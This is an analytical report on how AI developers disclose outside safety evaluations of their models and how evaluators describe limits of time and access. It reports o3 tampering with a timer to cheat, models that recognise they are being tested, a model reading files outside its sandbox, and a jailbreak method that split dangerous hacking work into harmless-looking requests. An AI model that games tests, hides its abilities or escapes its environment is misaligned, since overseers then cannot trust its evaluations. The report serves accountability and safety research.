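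Some information is both a company secret and evidence of risk, which leads to arguments and redactions, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings who spoke to Reuters. For example, figures for computing power might reveal how a company trains its models, but they may also be the best evidence of how quickly those models are becoming dangerous. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow only time-limited redactions to protect critical interests, but it counts intellectual property among those interests, which could cover a lot of information.

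*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to worry about even honest redactions. The science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods. An accountant's one-line opinion is informative because other accountants know which rules it followed. Without such rules, outsiders need to see an evaluator's evidence to judge its conclusion. METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic's research speed, but readers have to take much of them on trust.

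The companies' public position has moved towards the evaluators'. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, though, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that the talks were changing quickly. Anthropic could still edit METR's Mythos 5.2 summary, published in November, but METR had prepared those observations in September, so the terms may have predated the new policy.

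It is much easier for readers to notice a redaction than a change of wording. If a report says "Anthropic removed two figures for training compute", readers know what is missing. If a draft says that a model "plausibly crossed" a warning threshold and the final version says that the tester "could not confirm" that it had, both may be true, but readers of the final version won't know that anything happened. To separate the two, a tester or developer would have to disclose:

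- whether the developer could comment, redact, edit or veto;
- which of these powers it used;
- the subject of each redaction and the reason for it;
- whether any conclusion, or the tester's stated confidence in it, changed after the developer saw the draft, and why;
- whether the conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

METR's agreement for its November assessment allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. For its review of the February risk report, METR published both its original text and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Few contracts may allow testers to publish both versions, but a developer that made only factual corrections would lose little by letting the tester say so in one sentence.

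## What evaluators said about too little time or access

Evaluators have said several times that they lacked the time or information to reach a firm conclusion. Most of these statements come from METR, which publishes more about its working conditions than other testers do. Developers repeated some of the complaints in their system cards and left out others. They seldom replied in public, but a few times they gave the evaluator more access in the next evaluation or revised a document the evaluator had criticised.

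### METR's statements from o1 to o3

Nearly every test report contains a general caveat. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), for example, called their findings on OpenAI's o1 "preliminary in nature" and described them as a partial assessment using methods that were still changing quickly. This caveat would have applied however much time they had. METR's statements about the o1 models are more useful because METR explained what its testers couldn't do.

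In September 2024 METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini but couldn't confidently set an upper limit on their abilities in the time it had. The models reasoned and planned well, and many of their failures looked fixable. A few days of adjustments to the agent software, which lets a model use tools and act over many steps, had already raised their scores substantially, and a few more weeks might have raised them further. OpenAI included this limitation in its system card.

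On January 31, 2025, METR published an update on two later models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It called both evaluations preliminary. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 rather than the released model. OpenAI had disclosed this in its card, but at least one commentator still assumed that METR had tested the final o1, and METR had to correct this publicly. The update, which gave METR's full account, came about eight weeks after OpenAI released o1.

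After a week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, METR made a stronger statement, calling its tests insufficient to rule out large-scale risks. In the card for that model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "did not find any significant increase in safety risk" compared with existing models. These statements can both be true because OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.5 with older models, while METR was describing the limits of its own tests, which doesn't mean it expected a catastrophe. According to miclchen, OpenAI disclosed the seven days and the earlier checkpoint, so readers of the card could at least see that METR's test was small.

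METR described the limits of its evaluation most specifically for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released on April 16, 2025. It wrote that it evaluated them in a "relatively short time" and only with simple agent software, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. METR's main result, that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, is therefore probably an underestimate.

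In the card, OpenAI gave the length of METR's work, the main result and a link to the full report. It mentioned "known elicitation gaps" in general terms but left out that METR had remarked on the short time and expected higher scores. A reader who didn't follow the link would have had no reason to think that an hour and a half was an underestimate.

OpenAI did report a different limit, which concerned whether o3 was hiding some of its abilities. METR had caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all its attempts, but in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, which asked it to make software run faster. In some of these, o3 tampered with the timer. A model that cheats to get a high score might also hide what it can do if that served some other goal. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but it might not have been visible there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal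 reasoning. More time would have helped METR get higher scores out of o3, but settling whether it was holding back required a different kind of access.

OpenAI also reported METR's view that outsiders can give only "limited safety assurances" by testing a fully trained model. This limit would apply even if the test lasted three months.

Five days before the o3 release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This reply is reasonable for tests that a developer repeats on every new model, but it doesn't address METR's complaint, because somebody has to work out why an agent keeps failing and then rewrite the agent's software.

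### When METR got more access

A few months later, OpenAI gave METR more access and information for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered METR's assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward". Using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, a question METR couldn't settle for o3. OpenAI's checklist answers also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

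OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change, but it supplied what METR had said was missing. METR still warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly improved.

Anthropic went further that autumn in a pilot exercise on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. This was more access than METR had received in any earlier evaluation. Having both drafts was particularly useful because METR could check whether Anthropic's cuts had made the public version more reassuring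 than the full one. METR agreed that the risk was low.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came from a pilot with four companies, similarly states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is more helpful than general thanks for a company's cooperation because readers learn whether the missing material would have changed the result.

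The sabotage review was a fairly easy test of the relationship, though. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic had little to lose by being open. Anthropic might behave differently if an evaluator were about to conclude, just before a launch, that the risk was high.

### Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. miclchen notes that Anthropic doesn't state in its system card how long Apollo had access, and that Apollo has indicated it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

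According to the card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. This was a problem even apart from the short time available. Apollo looks for scheming by staging situations where a model could gain something by deceiving people. A model that recognises the staging may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

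Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These might have included building more realistic scenarios or checking whether the model behaved differently when it didn't suspect a test. Apollo expected the experiments to take "a significant amount of time", and Anthropic released the model without waiting for them.

Anthropic reported this well. It gave the dates of both checkpoints, the preliminary result and Apollo's reason for stopping, and it warned that the testing wasn't evidence for or against the model's alignment. It could have written something more flattering without stating anything false:

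> Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found no egregious misalignment.

Most readers would have taken that to mean the model passed. SB 53 wouldn't have required Anthropic to add that Apollo considered the tests uninformative, although a regulator might have argued that the sentence was misleading.

Apollo's decision shows that a specialist's existing tests no longer worked well on this model, which should make readers more cautious about anyone's tests of its alignment, including Anthropic's own. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and raised a related concern that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment. The two evaluators came to the same problem from different evidence, since Apollo had run tests and METR had read an unredacted report.

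The decision doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. It also differs from METR's choice not to evaluate GPT-5.5, which was partly due to a shortage of capacity and so doesn't indicate whether METR's tests would have worked. In both cases, the developer gave the reason.

If Apollo had published a few transcripts of the model remarking on the tests, other researchers could have judged how serious the problem was. Government testers have published results from short tests with warnings attached, but people tend to quote a well-known tester's assessment without the warnings. Apollo does accept some hurried jobs. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and Anthropic's card for that model included Apollo's findings.

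### Mythos 5 and tests that were too easy

In June 2026 METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of Claude Mythos 5. This was because its tasks were not hard enough, not because it lacked access. METR had chosen a minimal set of very hard tasks to get a quick upper limit, which works only if the model fails enough of them. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried before could solve. Another month of access might have taught METR little more about the limit unless it used the time to write harder tasks.

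METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. These failures are good reasons to doubt that it could run a long project alone, but they do not establish a clear limit because METR saw them in only a small number of tasks.

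METR added that a more confident assessment would require "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer." Anthropic could have supplied the information and perhaps some of the time, but METR or another evaluator would have had to build the harder tests. The same distinction helps with other complaints:

| What was lacking | Example | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the model | METR on o3 | The developer, by giving access earlier or releasing later |
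| Information | METR on o3's internal reasoning | The developer |
| Tasks that are hard enough | METR on Mythos 5 | The evaluator, with enough money and staff |
| Tests that the model doesn't recognise | Apollo on Opus 4.6 | The evaluator, but only with more time to develop them |
| Staff | METR on GPT-5.5 | The evaluator and its funders |

Apollo's case doesn't fit neatly into one row. The launch date left no time to work around the model's awareness of the tests, but that awareness wasn't a restriction Anthropic imposed.

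In its summary of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic treats METR's testing as consistent with the view that the model was well below the company's human engineers at AI research. That is accurate, but the sentence about METR doesn't mention that its tasks hadn't set an upper limit on the model's ability, so they couldn't show how far below the engineers it was. Anthropic could have written "METR found no evidence against our conclusion, but its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit," which would have been just as short and much more informative.

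### METR's October 2026 review

METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's reports earlier in the year, the sabotage report in March and the February risk report in May. It found that the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. Each time, METR published a second version of its review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and it promised to revise its opinion again if the final text differed in important ways. Readers learn more from a revised report than from a press statement, because they can compare the versions and see what the evaluator achieved.

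Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. It covered the period to July 15 and raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its review of the report's section on that risk on October 20.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That main reason gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and the review came out three months after the period it covered.

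The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In other words, they thought Anthropic's answer was probably right but that it hadn't shown this. Cotra describes one source of such doubts. When companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

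A developer could truthfully write in its next card that "METR agreed that the risk was low." Readers would probably assume that METR was satisfied with the evidence. They also wouldn't learn METR's reason, which matters more than the rating to anyone judging a stronger model.

METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who had checked every claim in the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what the monitoring missed could help someone evade it. But METR told readers that the withheld evidence was unfavorable without revealing it, and a developer could similarly describe withheld evidence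 in a system card.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let these criticisms stand. This is some evidence that it doesn't use its veto to suppress unwelcome conclusions, at least when the reviewer also accepts Anthropic's overall rating.

METR had only the internal report to work from, so "far from adequate" applies only to the evidence in that report, and Anthropic may have had better evidence elsewhere. The review also covers only misalignment, so METR's agreement doesn't extend to risks from chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's report to be that the company had run 133 million conversations with contractors without the filters meant to block help with such weapons.

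Anthropic's closest thing to a reply came five days before the review appeared, when it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access "to close the gap" between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic had probably seen METR's criticisms by then, but in the announcement it presented the new arrangement as the result of a commitment it had made in September and didn't defend the August report.

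Closer access solved only part of the problem. In the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the main difficulty was redaction. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they hid.

### Complaints that nobody hears

The complaints above concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't show that other developers treat their testers better. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, starting with one on GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models and involved no company. The list contains no report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI, though it is incomplete, since it omits the work on Mythos 5.

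METR says that xAI has given it access and free use of models. METR may have used them only for research, or it may have run tests that it never published. It has published no report on the conditions for testing an xAI model. Ranking developers by fewest complaints would put xAI above OpenAI, which has let METR test its models since GPT-4 and publish its criticisms.

Evaluators that publish nothing leave no public record of whether they had enough time or access. Some can't get permission to publish under their contracts, and others may not be interested. A security contractor that had four days to attack a model's safeguards might tell the developer that it needed ten, and the public would never hear about it.

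Evaluators that do publish may soften their complaints to protect their future access. METR's experience gives some reason for optimism. It criticised the conditions of its o3 test and then got better access to GPT-5, and it later got better access at Anthropic after criticising the February report. But METR is the best-known organisation in its field, and a developer that dropped it after a critical report would face awkward questions. A small company with one large client couldn't count on that protection.

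These examples are also biased because they come from an evaluator that kept its access. If a developer had stopped working with a tester after a complaint, the tester might have had nothing further to publish, and the public might never have connected the two events. Two cases of criticism followed by better access therefore can't show how often criticism leads to worse access.

Evaluators also have incentives to complain, because more access makes their work easier and more interesting, and a short deadline gives them an excuse for a weak result. Gyges considers METR too thinly staffed to check Anthropic, and more days with a model wouldn't fix that. A complaint deserves more weight if the evaluator explains what it would have done with the extra time, as Apollo did when it said it needed new experiments.

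Praise needs at least as much caution, because an evaluator loses nothing by giving it and it pleases the company that controls the evaluator's access. METR's favourable account of the GPT-5 test is fairly convincing because METR said which information it had received and what this let it check. If a tester thanked a developer for "excellent cooperation" and gave no details, readers would learn only that the two were on good terms.

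Developers could reduce the bias by asking every outside tester whether it had enough time and information and what it would have done with more, then printing the answers in the card. Testers would still have reasons to be polite, but they wouldn't have to volunteer a complaint, and readers would notice a blank answer more easily than a missing report.

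## Three late-2026 disclosures checked field by field

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and another for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. All three cards describe outside testing, and each can mislead someone who reads only part of it or consults no other source.

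The table checks one test from each card. METR studied how much the two Claude models could contribute to AI research, and Gray Swan measured how easily hidden instructions could hijack Astra. "Stated" means the fact is in the passage about the test. "Elsewhere" means it is in another document or another part of the card. "Absent" means it is in neither the passage nor its companion documents, though another chapter may mention it.

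| Field | METR on Mythos 5.1 | METR on Mythos 5.2 | Gray Swan on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's name | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Status | Elsewhere: a nonprofit | Elsewhere: a nonprofit | Stated: a developer of red-teaming tools |
| Dates or duration | Stated: 10 business days, without calendar dates | Stated: observations from September 23 | Absent |
| Version and safeguards | Elsewhere: general sentences that conflict | Stated: an early snapshot | Stated: a checkpoint with safeguards on |
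| Information supplied | Stated: 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and one undisclosed source | Stated: a questionnaire and an interview | Absent |
| Payment | Elsewhere: unpaid | Elsewhere: unpaid | Elsewhere: only OpenAI's general policy |
| Review rights | Elsewhere: Anthropic could edit, METR signed off | Elsewhere: the same terms | Elsewhere: only OpenAI's general policy |
| Tester's own publication | Elsewhere: METR's website | Elsewhere: METR's website | Absent |
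| Stated limits | Stated: preliminary, and not a check of any company threshold | Stated: METR was uncertain about full automation | Absent |

METR's passage on Mythos 5.1 is the most complete of the three descriptions, and the one on Astra is the least complete. Part of the difference comes from the kind of test, since Gray Swan didn't need to interview anyone to run prepared attacks. But OpenAI could easily have added the dates and the terms of payment.

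### Mythos 5.1 and the word "consistent"

Anthropic writes in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card that the model's ability to speed up the company's research is "in line with current trends". In the next sentence, it describes METR's findings as consistent with this assessment. A reader who stopped there would conclude that METR also found the model on trend.

METR's own text, nearly forty pages later, is more mixed. METR used three tests: its version of the contest to train a small language model quickly, an open-ended research task with a written report, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the training contest. METR considered this result consistent with an "above-trend increase in specific capabilities" relevant to AI research.

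The model performed below expert level on the other two tests, which demand the most judgement. METR tentatively argued that much real research gives slow, expensive or unclear feedback, so a model that excels when a score shows its progress may still be a poor researcher. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

That conclusion supports Anthropic's view that the model can't replace its researchers. "Consistent" is therefore a fair summary of METR's verdict, though it describes METR's evidence about the trend poorly. The contest result might also mean less than it seems, because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. METR's November assessment, which drew on internal data, is a better source on the trend.

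METR also wrote that it suspected Anthropic's technical staff had overestimated their productivity gains from Mythos Preview. In an April survey by Anthropic, the staff had reported an average gain of roughly fourfold. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than double. METR's comment shows that Anthropic's review of the text left in some disagreement, but it is weak evidence of METR's independence, because a smaller gain makes the model look less risky.

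A footnote mentions a source of evidence that is missing from the main list and that METR was "not able to disclose at this time". METR used it to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. This matters because METR had been unable to set such a limit for Mythos 5 in June. The source may have come from METR staff's work studying Anthropic from the inside, which began on August 12, but this is a guess.

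### Which Mythos 5.1 did the testers have?

Anthropic says the evaluations in the card used the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. But in the section on external testing, it says outsiders tested "different iterations of the model". Either statement could apply to METR, and METR's text doesn't make clear whether it tested a final snapshot.

In the card, the model's name appears in square brackets throughout METR's findings, which suggests that METR's draft used a different name and that someone replaced it before publication. This would be unsurprising, since METR discusses unreleased models by codename, but the original codename might have shown which snapshot METR had. METR prints the name without brackets on its website, so the text there shows no sign of a replacement.

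If METR's 10 business days ended before release day, they began no later than August 18. METR could have tested the final version for the whole period only if Anthropic had finished it two weeks before launch.

Anthropic's general statement about which snapshot was tested is wrong for the biology tests. Anthropic writes at the start of its summary of risk findings that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but explains a few pages later that the people who probed the model for help with weapons generally used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. A reader who relied on the first statement would record the wrong version for some of the most important tests in the card.

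Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, partly because of weaknesses these testers had noticed, such as a lack of original ideas and overly optimistic plans. Anthropic suspects these weaknesses are somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one, and it acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence in the conclusion.

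Anthropic also describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 in two ways, saying in one place that the model "has no safeguards" and in others that its safeguards are more permissive than Fable 5.1's. A filter like Fable 5.1's, which can pass requests about AI research to the older Opus 5, could have interfered with METR's work. That filter was probably off, since METR's model did much better than Opus 5 on the training contest.

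### Names that don't belong to testers

The Mythos 5.1 card names several organisations that didn't test the model. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop virology tasks that Anthropic then ran. SecureBio also created a multiple-choice virology test with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to the government's CAISI, although a search for "CAIS" will find both. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied two more evaluations.

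Anthropic identifies only by field the outside specialists who questioned the model about weapons, though they are the people a reader would most want to identify. Two of the chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was as helpful as Mythos 5, but a third gave Mythos 5.1 a zero on a scale of 0 to 4. Because there were so few chemists, readers would learn a good deal from knowing why one disagreed so sharply.

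Frontier Design Group, probably the organisation that Meta listed as Frontier Design, worked with Anthropic on an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. The group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. Five teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the finding goes against Anthropic's interest in showing that its model can't replace specialists.

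### Eleven "candidate breaks" and one strange incident

Anthropic hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on this and sent more than 6,500 requests, or about 88 an hour, so software probably sent many of them. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how long that took. Gray Swan also attacked the safeguards, and for its work Anthropic gives the number of test cases instead: 24 pieces of vulnerable code and 200 questions. These measures are too different to show which company tested the safeguards hardest.

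In the card's summary, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Trajectory Labs did report 11 candidate breaks, and four of those sessions produced a working exploit. The testers split the job into harmless-looking requests and used a second, weaker AI model to complete the dangerous steps.

Anthropic doesn't count these sessions as failures of its safeguards, because its policy allowed each request that Fable 5.1 answered. It also expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. This prediction may be right, but the passage includes no test of it. A report by Trajectory Labs would show whether it agreed with Anthropic's reading of the results, but Anthropic links only to the Trajectory Labs home page.

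An unnamed partner saw the new model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to Mythos 5.1 in its summary, but reports in the detailed account that the partner was testing final and near-final snapshots of Fable 5.1, the public version, and saw the behaviour in one of thousands of trials. The two models share the same weights, but a reader interested in the public product needs to know that it was Fable. The partner later found that the older Fable 5 had used the same exploit, so the behaviour wasn't new.

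Readers learned of two further incidents from a review by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the model access to many internal messages, asked it to compare them with a draft of the alignment chapter, and published the result. The review mentioned that staff had grouped the file-reading incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic then explained that external partners had made both observations and that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported.

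Developers usually have the power to approve what testers publish, but here a third party could stop the developer from publishing. A card can therefore omit an unfavourable finding even if the developer would have been willing to include it. Readers know of three such incidents instead of one because of a review by one of Anthropic's own models, though that review is no substitute for an independent one.

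### Mythos 5.2 and findings nearly seven weeks old

METR dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9, 47 days (31 US business days) later. That was enough time for another 20-business-day test, on a later version, with two weeks to spare.

The 47 days came after METR's observations, which mark the end of that piece of work, so the gap doesn't measure how long METR tested the model. Recording a two-month evaluation because the card mentions "September" and "November" would be a serious error.

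METR's summary connects "Model 3 Early", its label for the early snapshot it tested, to Mythos 5.2. The label alone doesn't identify the product. Anthropic's August risk report had used "Model 1" and "Model 2" for models the company had no plans to release, so a reader might assume that Model 3 was another of these.

How much the snapshot's age matters depends on the finding. METR believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified results. Later training rarely removes such an ability, so this probably holds for the released model too. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. That finding is less certain to hold for the released model, because seven more weeks of work might have reduced the weaknesses that led METR to it.

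The evidence for the improvement was also fairly narrow. METR relied mainly on the same training contest as before, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. If Anthropic does train its models for tasks like the contest, the result could exaggerate how much better the new model is at research in general. The comparison with "Fable 5.1" is also hard to interpret. If METR used the public version with its filters on, Opus 5 may have answered some of the requests. Or METR may have used the better-known name for a model it had already tested as Mythos 5.1.

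METR had also learned more by the release date, having published its assessment of research at Anthropic four days before the card appeared. A reader who ignored the summary's reference to that assessment might mistake METR's September opinion for its latest.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two documents. He objected to Anthropic's decision that the new model had not reached its threshold for automated research, given METR's estimate that research at the company was already moving almost twice as fast. That estimate doesn't exactly match Anthropic's threshold, which for Mythos 5.1 required a sustained doubling caused by AI. But the later assessment makes the disagreement much easier to understand.

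UK AISI, which got no early access to Mythos 5.1, appears again in the Mythos 5.2 card. Mowshowitz lists a section on UK AISI's testing in the card's alignment chapter. This fits the Telegraph's October report that the White House had dropped its objection to early British tests. The section's placement suggests that UK AISI studied the model's behavior. UK AISI's name alone doesn't establish that it also tested the model's hacking ability, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7.

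Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), does not help identify outside evaluators. It says that "testers" found the models clearer communicators than earlier ones, and that the models helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations during "prerelease testing". Both statements sound like early users' reports on a product, so counting the testers as external evaluators would credit Anthropic with safety testing it never claimed.

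### GPT-6 Astra and the two summaries

Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It would therefore be useful to know who outside the company had tried to break the model's safeguards.

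OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day as the card, refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but doesn't name any outside tester, so someone who read only the overview wouldn't know whom to ask to confirm the claim. The full card names Gray Swan for its work on prompt injection. The Cabinet Office's statement to ITPro shows that UK AISI tested Astra before release, but not what the institute found. Its phrase "only last week" could refer to the test or to the model's release, so the date of the test is also unclear.

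The overview also gives no indication that an outside team checked Astra after the fixes, though one may have. OpenAI writes that it retested Astra against jailbreaks found earlier and used its latest internal attackers to validate the improvements. By this account, outsiders helped find weaknesses and OpenAI itself confirmed the fixes, much as with GPT-5.5, when UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration.

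Gray Swan's test showed a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own evaluation, which illustrates why a second measurement is worth having. OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%, presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the estimated success rate for attackers fell by a factor of only about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

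The two sets of figures use different units. OpenAI's is an average for each query. Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance *p* for a single attempt on Astra would satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.085,

which gives a *p* of about 0.6%. The same calculation for Sol gives about 2.1%. On this rough common scale, Gray Swan's attacks worked on Astra nearly three times as often as OpenAI's did, and the improvement over Sol was about three and a half times.

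OpenAI's training may explain much of the difference. The company trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in its internal test, and models usually do best on the kinds of problems they were trained for. Gray Swan's attacks may also have been harder. In either case, the 99.79% figure alone gives too favourable a picture of the model's resistance.

Gray Swan's result may be a little favourable too. The attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, about five months before Astra's release, so nobody designed them for this model. An attacker who could study Astra and adapt might do better. OpenAI also warns that scores for older models may reflect later versions, so Gray Swan may not have tested Sol as first released. The "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" might not have had the exact safeguards customers got.

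Anthropic's passage on prompt injection in Mythos 5.1 names UK AISI and CAISI as Gray Swan's partners, while OpenAI's passage on prompt injection in Astra names only Gray Swan. A reader collecting names from the two would conclude that the British government tested Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's, when the reverse is true.

OpenAI's change log makes its card easier to cite accurately. It lists revisions on September 9, 22 and 29. One change corrected health scores that a faulty setup had affected, and others expanded on the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI now points readers to those limits in the card's opening section, but not in the corresponding paragraph of the separate overview. Because the card has changed, anyone who quotes it should give the date of the version they read.

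### Google's names and findings

Google's documents don't fit the table, because each column pairs a tester with a test, and Google published the two separately. The comparison also has to use older models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show how Google reported on Gemini 4.

Google named outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro in its launch post but not in its safety report. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Future of Life Institute's survey is the useful second source. Neither the post nor the survey links a tester to a finding.

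Google's disclosure is weaker than Anthropic's account of METR, which gives the tester's name, evidence and conclusions in one place. It compares better with Anthropic's account of the biology experts, since both companies reported results from people they didn't name. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro also gives more detail about its findings than OpenAI's overview gives about the outside attacks on Astra. Google's account mainly lacks a link between documents the company has already published, which it could provide by printing each tester's name beside that tester's finding.
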